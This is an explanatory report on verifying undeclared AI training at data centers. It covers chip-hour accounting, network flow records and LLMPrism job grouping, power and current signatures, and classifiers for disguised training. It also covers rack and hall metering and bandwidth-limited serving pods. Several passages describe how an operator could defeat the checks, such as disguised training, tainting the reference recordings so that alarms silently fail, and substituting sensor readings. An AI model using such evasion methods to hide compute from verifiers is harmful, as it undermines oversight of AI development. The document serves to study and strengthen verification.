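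The verifier can also estimate undeclared computation from chip-hours, without knowing how much energy each operation uses. It uses meters on the servers to count the hours the chips were busy, then subtracts the hours the declared work should have taken if the operator ran it efficiently. For example, a declared training run of 10²⁴ operations on H100s takes about 556,000 chip-hours at 50% of full speed. If the meters recorded 700,000 busy hours, 144,000 would be unexplained. At the same speed, the chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10²³ undeclared operations in those hours.

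The weak point is the assumed efficiency. If the operator had only managed 40%, the declared run would have needed 694,000 chip-hours, and almost none would be unaccounted for. Efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's full speed, depending on the job, hardware and software. Baker and colleagues propose basing the assumption on what similar runs have achieved, and helping honest operators reach that efficiency. They would also compare each job's power pattern with the one expected for the declared work, because an operator who found a more efficient way to run a job might also change its pattern.

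## What can the shared network show about which machines work together?

To subtract a declared job's chip-hours from a site's total, a verifier has to know which chips ran the job. Network traffic is a better guide than power readings, because the machines in a training run exchange gradients in every iteration and need to exchange little data with machines on other jobs.

Network equipment supplies two kinds of data. A link counter measures the total traffic through one switch port, much as a power meter measures the total power on a feed. A flow record logs which two machines exchanged data, when, and how much.

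### Why link counters aren't enough

Link counters are easy to get. Zhang, Roughan and colleagues explain in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Traffic Matrix Estimation* that essentially every network device counts the bytes each of its ports sends and receives. A monitoring program collects the counts at intervals, five minutes in their case.

Suppose four racks, W, X, Y and Z, each send 90 gigabytes to other racks and receive 90 in five minutes. Counters that record only these totals would read the same in three different cases. W may have exchanged data only with X, and Y only with Z, which would suggest two separate jobs. The pairs may instead have been W with Y and X with Z. Or each rack may have sent 30 gigabytes to each of the other three, as it might in one large job.

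The gap between the number of counter readings and the number of unknowns widens quickly as a site grows. With 64 rack switches, the counters give 128 totals, 64 for data sent and 64 for data received. But each switch can send to 63 others, so there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 unknown amounts. Counters higher up in the network add some information, but the extra links also create more routes to tell apart. *ATME* (Hu, Qiao and Luo) describes a small network with eight rack switches and six larger ones, which has 24 link readings for more than 100 possible routes.

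Network engineers call the full table of who sends how much to whom a traffic matrix, and they have developed ways to estimate it from link counters. The starting point is

y = A × x

where y is the list of counter readings and x is the list of unknown amounts. A describes the routing, with a 1 wherever a given flow crosses a given link and a 0 elsewhere. *Time-Varying Network Tomography* (2000), from Bell Labs, points out that pairs of machines typically far outnumber links, so many different values of x fit the same readings. An estimator needs an assumption to choose among them.

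A common choice is the gravity model, which assumes that the traffic from one place to another is proportional to the total that the first sends and the total that the second receives. Zhang and colleagues start from a similar assumption, that a packet's destination doesn't depend on its source, and depart from it only as much as needed to match the counters. Their method worked well on data from a large internet provider. In the four-rack example, though, the starting assumption already matches the counters, so the method would report an even spread among all four racks even if the site was running two separate jobs. Zhang and colleagues warn that any such estimate is only as good as the information added to the measurements.

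The assumption suits data centers badly, because most racks exchange data with only a few others. Hu and colleagues cite a 75-rack site where each rack exchanged most of its traffic with at most ten others. In *The Nature of Data Center Traffic* (2009), Kandula, Sengupta and colleagues collected about a petabyte of detailed logs from 1,500 servers and examined whether simple counters could have replaced them. According to Hu and colleagues, the counters in effect could not.

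Hu and colleagues got better results by adding a list of which tenant rents which machine. They assumed that different tenants' machines exchange nothing, applied the gravity model within each tenant, and adjusted the result to fit the counters. In one set of simulations, about 90% of their estimates were within 50% of the true value, compared with about 40% for two older methods. But the improvement comes from knowing in advance which machines are likely to work together, which is what a verifier wants to find out. The verifier would have to get the list from the operator or landlord, and it wouldn't show whether a tenant's machines were running one job or several.

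### Flow records and the LLMPrism system

Flow records show directly which machines exchanged data. Each record typically contains the source and destination addresses, the start time, the duration, the amount of data and the switches it passed through. A switch can supply the data for these records by copying the relevant parts of passing packets to a separate server, which hardly disturbs the jobs.

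Flow records used to be impractical at this scale. Hu and colleagues calculated that a switch serving 30 ordinary servers might have to track 36,000 flows at once, when a common switch model could handle about 1,700 per line card. AI training traffic is easier to record. Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi (2026) find in *MonkeyTree* that each chip sends most of its traffic to just one other chip, in a few very large flows.

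The best evidence that flow records can identify jobs comes from *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud. Huawei rents out machines for training and wanted to know why some customers' jobs ran slowly. It knew which machines each customer had rented but not how the customer had divided them among jobs, and customers didn't want to share those details. LLMPrism uses only network traffic to work out which machines are running the same job.

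It first puts two chips in the same group if any record shows them exchanging data. It merges groups that share a chip, so two chips can end up together without communicating directly.

This leaves most jobs in several pieces, because the network switches can't record traffic on a server's internal links. In tensor parallelism, the chips within a server share the calculations for each layer of a large model and exchange their results over those links. Each chip then exchanges gradients with the chips that hold the same part of the model in other servers, so one job on servers with eight chips can look like eight unrelated groups on the network. LLMPrism therefore merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers, using the provider's map of which chip is in which server.

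Take six machines, A to F, with two chips each. In one minute, the switches record six pairs of chips exchanging data.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairs in the flow records | A1–B1, B1–C1, A2–B2, B2–C2, D1–E1, D2–E2 |
| Groups of connected chips | A1 B1 C1; A2 B2 C2; D1 E1; D2 E2 |
| Machines each group occupies | A B C; A B C; D E; D E |
| Jobs after merging | A B C; D E |

A1 and C1 are in the same group because both exchange data with B1. Machine F appears in no record, so it may be idle or running a job that fits on one machine.

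The merging rule can also combine two separate jobs. If chips A1, B1 and C1 were running one job and A2, B2 and C2 another, the records would look exactly the same, and LLMPrism would report a single job. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, describe a Microsoft scheduler that deliberately packed small jobs onto shared servers. A large training run normally fills its servers, so this error matters less for the jobs that a limit on training would cover.

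### Finding the training steps

After finding a job, LLMPrism identifies the purpose of each exchange. Besides gradients, machines may exchange intermediate results in pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers of the model on different chips. The gaps between flows are longer between training steps than within them, so at each flow the program calculates the probability that a new step has begun and marks a boundary if it exceeds 95%.

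LLMPrism then counts how many different flow sizes each pair of chips uses in a step. Pipeline exchanges are small and all the same size, while a gradient exchange is large and splits into flows of several sizes. If a pair usually has only one size per step, LLMPrism labels its traffic as pipeline traffic, and otherwise as gradient traffic. Lost or incomplete records can make a gradient pair look like a pipeline pair, so the program checks the labels for consistency. If chip 1 shares gradients with chip 2, and chip 2 with chip 3, then chips 1 and 3 must belong to the same gradient group.

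Each training step ends with a burst of gradient traffic, so the end of the burst marks the end of the step. LLMPrism uses these end points to build a timeline of computation and communication for every chip.

Jiang and colleagues tested the grouping on a cluster of 2,880 chips. From one minute of records, LLMPrism found 19 training jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the teams running them. For five jobs of 1,024 chips each, also using one minute of records, it labeled every communicating pair correctly, compared with 96% without the consistency check. In a separate 1,024-chip job, LLMPrism's timeline matched the training software's logs to within 0.3%, or less than 5 milliseconds for a 1.5-second step.

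These results are excellent, but the grouping test used one snapshot of one cluster. The accuracy figures also apply only to cooperative users, because the teams in the tests would benefit from having slow jobs fixed and had no reason to disguise their traffic.

### Groups that aren't training

Grouping machines by the data they exchange attributes the traffic to a job, but it doesn't show what the job is doing. Huawei's platform existed for training, so a group of machines exchanging data there was almost certainly a training job. At a mixed site, it could easily be something else. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 155,410-chip Alibaba fleet where online inference makes up 54.6% of the workload and training 19.5%. Large serving jobs there also spread over several servers and need fast connections between them. DeepSeek's 18-server decoding unit would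 also show up as a group of 18 machines.

A group's size gives some indication of whether it is training or serving. A serving fleet made of separate 144-chip units should appear as many groups of that size, whereas a 2,048-chip training run should appear as one much larger group. However, the grouping rule could also join serving units together when separate machines handle prefilling and decoding, because the prefilling machines have to pass on their results. If each prefilling machine can send work to any decoding unit, a few minutes of records could be enough to make the whole fleet look like one job. A verifier would probably have to ignore connections below some threshold, and would need tests on real serving traffic to set it.

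LLMPrism's labels don't solve this problem, because it treats every job as training. A serving replica's messages change size as requests join and leave its batch. LLMPrism labels a pair of chips as exchanging gradients if they send messages of several sizes in a step, so it would probably mislabel much of the serving traffic.

Timing is more promising. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) describes training traffic as predictable in fine detail, while ordinary cloud traffic is predictable only in broad outline. A verifier could check whether all the machines in a group stop for a large exchange at regular intervals, as they do in synchronous training. But AI serving also differs from ordinary cloud traffic. A model's specialized sub-networks exchange data constantly in both serving and training, and Zabreyko and colleagues report that in training these exchanges can carry as much data as the gradient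 exchange. Jiang and colleagues tested only training jobs, so their results don't show how often serving would be mistaken for training.

The largest training runs may not share a network with other jobs. Li and colleagues left the pre-training of Alibaba's biggest models out of their data because it typically runs on dedicated clusters. Grouping machines by job is easy there but adds little, since nearly every machine belongs to the same job.

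### What the switches miss

Most of the data that chips exchange in training never reaches a network switch. Zabreyko and colleagues calculated the traffic for one iteration of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 128 chips. Tensor parallelism accounts for 68.8 terabytes, all of it inside the servers. Gradient exchange adds 2.1 terabytes and pipeline traffic adds 0.07, so only about 3% of the total crosses the network. That is still more than enough traffic to show which machines work together, but its volume is a poor measure of how much computation they did.

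A job that fits inside one server leaves no flow records of this kind, and the same may be true of a job that fits inside one of the tightly linked 72-chip racks. At the speed assumed earlier for newer chips, such a rack could perform about 6 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, which is below 10²⁴, the lowest limit on total training among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. To train a much larger model in that time, an operator has to combine many racks, which have to exchange gradients through the switches.

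The machines that appear in the records also depend on which switches produce them. In a common method of exchanging gradients, the chips form a ring and each passes data to the next. If a ring spans several racks, only one flow leaves each rack and one enters it, however many of the job's machines are inside. Suppose a job uses machines 1 to 4 in one rack and 5 to 8 in another, and the ring runs in that order. Traffic passes between the racks only from machine 4 to machine 5 and from machine 8 back to machine 1. Records from the spine switches would therefore list four of the eight machines. The verifier needs records from the rack switches to find the others.

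Some newer networks use "rail-optimized" designs, which connect the first chip of every server to one switch, the second chip to another, and so on, so a switch doesn't correspond to a rack. The groups A1 B1 C1 and A2 B2 C2 from the example would then appear at different switches, and a verifier with records from only one switch couldn't complete the merging step.

At Huawei, the provider supplied both the records and the map of chips and servers, but at a site under inspection, the provider may be the operator that the verifier is checking. Despite their weakness, link counters can help the verifier check for missing records. The flow records for a port should add up to roughly its counter's byte count, so a large shortfall would show that some are missing. This check works only if the verifier gets the counter readings through a channel that the operator can't alter. Flow records also list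 the machines of tenants who aren't under inspection, so their confidentiality protections have to cover network data too.

### Why a rack is not a job

At Alibaba, it would often have been wrong to skip the network and treat each rack as one job, although that would be simpler. *Crux* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2024) covers two weeks of work on one of the company's training clusters, which had more than 2,000 chips and ran over 5,000 jobs, sometimes more than 30 at once. Zabreyko and colleagues found in their analysis of that report that almost half of the jobs were fragmented, with their machines scattered over different racks.

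Fragmentation happens because jobs of different sizes start and finish at different times. A new job has to use whatever machines are free, and these may be in several racks. Operators try to avoid this because machines on the same switch communicate faster. In Alibaba's larger fleet, a standard gradient exchange got 27% more bandwidth when all the machines shared a switch. But Microsoft's scheduler allowed a job to be spread out if the wait grew too long, and Jeon and colleagues found jobs of more than eight chips on anywhere from two to 16 servers.

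Perfect packing wouldn't remove the problem either, because jobs can still share racks. Suppose each rack holds eight machines and every job needs 12. The first job fills one rack and half of the next, and the second job starts in the other half. Zabreyko and colleagues prove that simple training jobs can always be arranged so that each rack has at most two jobs that extend into other racks, and that in some cases this is the best possible result. For a 2,048-chip run, which would fill 32 such racks, sharing a rack at each end makes little difference. Assuming that each rack belongs to a single job is least reliable for small and medium runs.

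Cao and colleagues also ran two language-model jobs side by side to measure how much they slowed each other down. One used 64 chips in eight servers, with four servers under each of two rack switches. The other used 16 chips in four servers under the same two switches. A power meter on either rack would have measured power drawn by parts of both jobs.

A job can also move while it is running. *MonkeyTree* reduces congestion by moving machines' work to other racks. In tests on real hardware, a move took about nine seconds, not counting the wait for the current step to finish. In a simulated cluster of 1,024 chips, it had to rearrange jobs about every 102 minutes. A verifier at such a site couldn't rely on last week's list of which machines work together, but it could repeat the grouping often, since LLMPrism needs only a minute of records.

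### Using the machine list to add up power

Once the verifier has a job's machine list, it can add the readings from those machines' meters:

P_job = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

where P₁ to Pₙ are the power readings of the job's n machines at the same moment. In the six-machine example, suppose A, B and C draw 8 kilowatts each, D and E draw 6 each, and idle machine F draws 2. The job on A, B and C uses 24 kilowatts, and the job on D and E uses 12.

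Rack meters wouldn't show those figures directly. If one rack holds A, B and D and the other holds C, E and F, they read 22 and 16 kilowatts, and neither number belongs to a job. But the machine list can still help. Let a be the power of each machine in the first job and b the power of each machine in the second. If the verifier knows that F is idle and draws 2 kilowatts, then

2a + b = 22

a + b + 2 = 16

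The solution is a = 8 and b = 6. The verifier needs the list to know which equations to write. Given the list, two rack readings are enough to separate two jobs, provided that all the machines in a job draw about the same power. That assumption is reasonable for averages over an hour of synchronous training, but less so for serving replicas that handle different numbers of requests.

Traffic timing provides a check on the result. When a group of machines stops exchanging data, their combined power should fall at about the same time. If it doesn't, some machines may be missing from the list, or the machines may have started other work. If the meters are fast enough to show the training cycle, the verifier can also compare each job's power with its step times from the flow records. This could show which job a spectral line on the site feed belongs to without relying on the operator's training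 logs. Batteries can remove the cycle from a rack's power draw, but they don't change the timing of its network traffic.

The rack equations can be solved only when the racks contain different mixtures of jobs. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, each rack held four servers from the larger job. If each had also held two from the smaller one, both rack meters would measure the same sum, 4a + 2b, and network data could not separate a from b. The verifier would then need a reading from at least one of the servers.

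## How much do meters closer to the chips help?

Meters closer to the chips make it easier to attribute power to individual jobs, because each reading combines fewer jobs. The feed of a 100-megawatt data center supplies about 77,000 chips, while a power cord to one server supplies eight, usually all working on the same job.

The 2,048-chip run draws 2.7% of the power on the site feed. If the whole run is in one 10-megawatt hall, it draws 27% of that hall's power and all of the power in most of the racks it occupies. Hall meters improve the search for a spectral line by less, because of the square-root rule. If the serving replicas are independent, the run size at which the line equals the serving noise falls from about 1,450 chips on the site feed to about 460 on a hall meter. The ten hall readings also add up to the site's computing load, so a verifier loses nothing by using hall meters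 instead of the site feed.

Meters closer to the chips show which machines used the power, and possibly what they were doing with it. They don't necessarily give a more accurate total, because their errors can all go in the same direction.

### Recognizing training from one chip's current

Gargiulo and Kulp tested how much can be learned from a single chip's current. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. A verifier could own such a probe, and the operator's software couldn't alter its readings. However, it responds only to fluctuations faster than 34 hertz, so it can't measure steady current, and a verifier would still need an ordinary meter to find how much power or energy a job uses.

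The dataset contains 930 five-second recordings, with about 10 million readings a second. Of these, 680 cover 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three types of training, with ten recordings of each. The other 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

They calculated 30 features from each recording, such as how the signal's strength divides among frequencies. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that decide by majority, then sorted the recordings into AI and non-AI work, and a second forest sorted the AI work into training and inference. On models that the forests had not learned from, 97% of the answers were correct. Always guessing training, the most common class, would have been right 55% of the time.

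The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's parameters. This step probably depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less current. A much cheaper instrument might be enough to detect it, since accuracy was still 95% with only 38,000 readings a second.

These results apply to one chip running one workload at a time, and the inference recordings contain only prefilling, no decoding. Kimpson later rebuilt the classifier from the published recordings and applied it to another set of H200 recordings. The basic version labeled none of the decoding and 2.4% of the prefilling as training. A version that had also learned from disguised training labeled all of the prefilling as training. The rebuilt classifier was somewhat less accurate than the original, but the result still shows that a classifier can do well on one set of recordings and mislabel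 an honest operator's inference as training on another.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained only on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the parameter update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a two-month run would take between 2.8 and 6.5 months on the same chips.

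### Using the chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips already measure their power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, and report them through standard management software. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine such readings, taken once a second, are enough to identify training. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. Their random forest classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches correctly and wrongly labeled about 3% of the stretches without training as training.

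The 98.2% includes types of disguised training that the classifier had learned from. For types it had not learned from, the average detection rate was 92%, and the lowest was 43%, for a disguise designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguises that involved several chips in one server.

The classifier did better on unfamiliar chips when it had learned from a variety of hardware. After training on eight types of chip, it recognized undisguised work on the ninth with more than 99% accuracy. When it was trained on a single consumer card, it often had less than 50% accuracy on data-center chips. A verifier therefore needs examples from a range of hardware, though perhaps not from every type of chip at the site.

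The main weakness is that the readings pass through software on the operator's machines. The operator could replace them with invented or old ones, and no classifier could correct for that. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a tamper-resistant path from the sensors, a signature on every reading, and proof that nobody has modified the monitoring software.

This matters less when a cloud provider is checking its own tenants. A tenant who controls only its own programs can't change what the provider's system reads, so the provider could use these sensors to check whether a tenant that declared a serving workload is training instead. A verifier who doesn't trust the provider couldn't rely on the result.

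Meters farther out can also pick up power use that a chip's sensors miss. Rahman and Tajdari put a household smart plug on a desktop computer during 49 of the workloads. During ordinary work, the plug measured 68 to 80 watts more than the chip's own sensors. For some disguises, the difference rose to 180 to 230 watts because they kept the CPU busy. Combining meters at both levels may therefore work best.

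### Learning only the declared work

A classifier needs examples of training, and its results depend on how well those examples match what the operator runs. The temporary code access that Scher and Thiergart propose would instead let inspectors record the signature of the declared work, meaning the pattern it produces on the meter. Later the inspectors would need only the meter, and would look for departures from that signature. Scher and Thiergart judged this highly feasible within two years but weren't sure how stable a signature would be.

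Kimpson found no earlier study that had tried this with an external sensor, and tested it on one H200 with the same type of probe. The 23.4 hours of recordings used a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decoding, prefilling and idling.

The method cuts the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features for each. It then fits an isolation forest to the declared windows, without needing any examples of AI training. The forest has 500 trees, each of which divides the windows at random values of random features until they are separated. Unusual windows take fewer divisions to separate than typical ones, so they get higher anomaly scores.

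The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed in separate recordings of decoding and idling. Windows begin one second apart. The alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold and stops after five in a row score below it.

On the test day, the chip alternated between serving and training, as it might at a site that fills gaps in demand with other work. The signature check detected all 188 complete training episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while the alarm was already on. A classifier that learned from examples of training on the same chip also detected all 188, so the main advantage of the signature check is that it doesn't need those examples.

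Kimpson also ran training and serving as two jobs sharing the chip, with training taking roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of its time. An outside meter can't divide the chip's power between such jobs, but the check still detected work beyond what was declared, flagging every window that contained a complete training step. The margin was thin, with a lowest score of 0.658 in the hardest case against a threshold of 0.629. Each division of the chip's time was recorded only once, and all the recordings came from the development stage.

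There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and it came while the chip was idle. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and serving for only 28 minutes. There were no false alarms during serving, but the recording is so short that the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

At that rate, inspectors could not investigate every alarm at a large site, but they could count how many chips are in alarm at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 175 of 10,000 serving chips would be in alarm at any moment, whereas a 2,048-chip training run would keep about 2,000 in alarm for weeks. This comparison assumes the false alarms are independent. A new version of the serving software could set off thousands of chips together, and inspectors would then have to record the declared work again.

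An alarm also means only that the work doesn't match the declaration. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, so a tenant that started an ordinary physics simulation without declaring it would look the same as one that started training. A site that serves dozens of models would also need recordings of all of them. Kimpson used one model, so the effect of adding more is unknown.

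### When the recordings of declared work are wrong

The check relies on a set of recordings called the reference. Some of them train the forest to recognize what is normal, and the others set the threshold. Mistakes in one group can have the opposite effect from mistakes in the other.

| Forest learned from | Threshold set with | Training episodes | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, prefilling, idling | Decoding, idling | All 188 detected | One false alarm |
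| Decoding | Decoding | Alarm nearly always on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decoding | Decoding, idling | All 188 missed | No alarms |

In the middle row, nobody recorded the chip while it was idle, so idling gets high scores for being unfamiliar and keeps the alarm on. The check is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing workload.

In the last row, the forest was also fitted without idle windows, but idle windows were used to help set the threshold. Their high scores raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of the training that the check was supposed to find. The alarm does not go off during declared work or training, so the verifier has no sign of a problem.

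Training in the reference can cause the same silent failure. The threshold is set so that 5% of the threshold recordings score above it, so once about 5% of those recordings contain training, the threshold rises to the level of training. If the training is in the recordings used to fit the forest, the forest scores it as normal. An operator could do this on purpose, but an unlogged experiment while the reference is being recorded would have a similar effect.

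A verifier can look for silent failures by running known training on the chip and confirming that the check flags it. The check flagged all windows of known training with the complete reference, but only 0.17% of them with the reference in the last row.

The check can pass this test and still miss training that shares a chip with serving. When Kimpson added just enough training to the threshold recordings to hide the hardest shared-chip job, the check still flagged more than 99% of the windows in which training ran alone on the chip. The test should therefore include training mixed with the declared serving. Inspectors should also supervise the recordings and spread them over several days. A reference made from about four minutes of decoding on one day flagged 29% of the decoding on other days.

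### How many meters, and where?

The table uses the same 100-megawatt site, with five servers to a rack and 10 megawatts to a hall. The last column shows how far researchers have tested whether meters at each level can tell jobs apart.

| Meter on | Meters needed | Chips behind each | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site feed | 1 | 77,000 | Simulated search for training |
| Hall | 10 | 7,700 | No known test |
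| Rack | 1,900 | 40 | Splitting known jobs on ordinary processors |
| Server | 9,600 | 8 | Chips' own sensors, up to eight chips |
| Chip | 77,000 | 1 | Current probe and chips' own sensors |

Baker and colleagues describe the same tradeoff. A few standard electricity meters might cover a whole site. Precise readings for each chip could require new server designs that leave room for a sensor between the power supply and the chip. Covering every data-center chip under an international agreement would take millions of these sensors. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper than one per chip, but would have larger errors.

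Metering racks or halls would be a natural compromise, but there appears to be no published test of whether a meter at either level can tell training from serving. Kimpson did not try one probe on several chips, and Rahman and Tajdari tested nothing larger than a single server. The tracker that looks for a training cycle in a site's power could presumably use a hall meter too, but the evidence for it comes from simulations.

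A rack meter may be able to pick up the signs that the chip studies found. Power supplies smooth out fluctuations shorter than about a millisecond. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the stages of training differ most clearly below 200 hertz, where each fluctuation lasts at least five milliseconds, so much of the difference might get through an ordinary supply. The dips from all the chips in a synchronous run should also add up. But the large capacitors in Nvidia's newest racks can smooth out changes of up to about 60 milliseconds, so a meter outside such a rack would probably miss the dips.

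Another way to use fewer meters is to measure only a random sample of chips. If 2,048 of 77,000 chips were running undeclared training, a sample of 171 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The operator must not know which chips are in the sample, because it could otherwise schedule the training on other chips. The verifier also needs to be able to trust an alarm from a single chip. An alarm that lasts for days would be much more convincing than one that lasts for seconds.

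### Keeping training and serving apart

Hall meters can measure training and serving separately if the operator keeps the two in separate halls. Any sign of a large training run in a serving hall would then be suspicious, whoever owned it. Separation would also make it easier to shut down training in an emergency. Scher and Thiergart warn that cutting power to a site that also does important non-AI work would harm people uninvolved in the dispute.

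Strictly separating training from serving would reduce the operator's flexibility. DeepSeek, for example, moves machines from serving to training at night, and under strict separation those machines would stand idle. Separate halls also don't physically prevent the operator from training in the serving hall, so the verifier would still have to check that hall.

Limits on network links address that problem more directly. Scher and Thiergart propose confining serving to groups of 128 chips, or pods, with only slow links to the outside. Inspectors and cameras can confirm the wiring without access to the operator's code.

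Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, illustrates the limit. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod that serves the model needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second for text, roughly 1.5 million times less.

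Newer training methods narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which brings the requirement down to 13.1 megabytes a second. They therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second. This is enough for text but would make training about 100 times slower, even with the newer methods.

Loading the model into the pod at that speed would take 75 days, so the design needs a physical switch that briefly restores the fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. The limit could also block services that produce images or video. It wouldn't prevent rollouts or the generation of synthetic training data, which put little traffic on the network and may make up a growing part of training. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless considered the method highly feasible and estimated in 2024 that it would take less than two years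 to prepare.

At a mixed site, only the serving chips would need to be in pods. The chips used for permitted training could keep their fast network, and the verifier could concentrate its closest meters on them.

### Checking the declaration itself

The operator could also keep a detailed schedule of what every chip does. Scher and Thiergart call this a registry and think operators could set one up in less than a year. For training, it would include the data, the settings and saved copies of the model, so that someone else could repeat the run. These records are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the verifier would have to check the registry without seeing its contents.

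One way to do this is to re-run samples of the declared work. The operator supplies the saved state of the model at some point in the run, and a trusted set of computers repeats the next stretch to test whether it produces the declared result. If 5% of the stretches in the registry were false, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Re-running can also establish how much energy the declared work needs, which greatly reduces the uncertainty in an energy total.

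Scher and Thiergart rate this approach as moderately feasible and estimate that it needs one to five years of development. It depends on jointly secured clusters, which nobody has built yet. Baker and colleagues also say that recognizing data and code an operator has designed to pass the test is an unsolved problem.

Re-running also checks only declared work, so Baker and colleagues combine it with compute accounting to look for anything the operator left out.

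Traffic records could fill the same gap. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose adding network devices that compute a cryptographic commitment for all the data passing through them. The commitment is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the data but would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The operator would later supply the data to a neutral data center that both sides had built and secured. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the codes and then check whether the work complied with the agreement.

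Harack and colleagues think such off-chip devices might take only months to design and deploy, since they don't require the most advanced chips. But they leave open how difficult and expensive it would be to install them at scale. The verifier would also have to make sure that no traffic bypassed the devices, and small transmitters are hard to rule out in a building full of electronics. They judge that nobody can verify compliance with rules on data-center computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.
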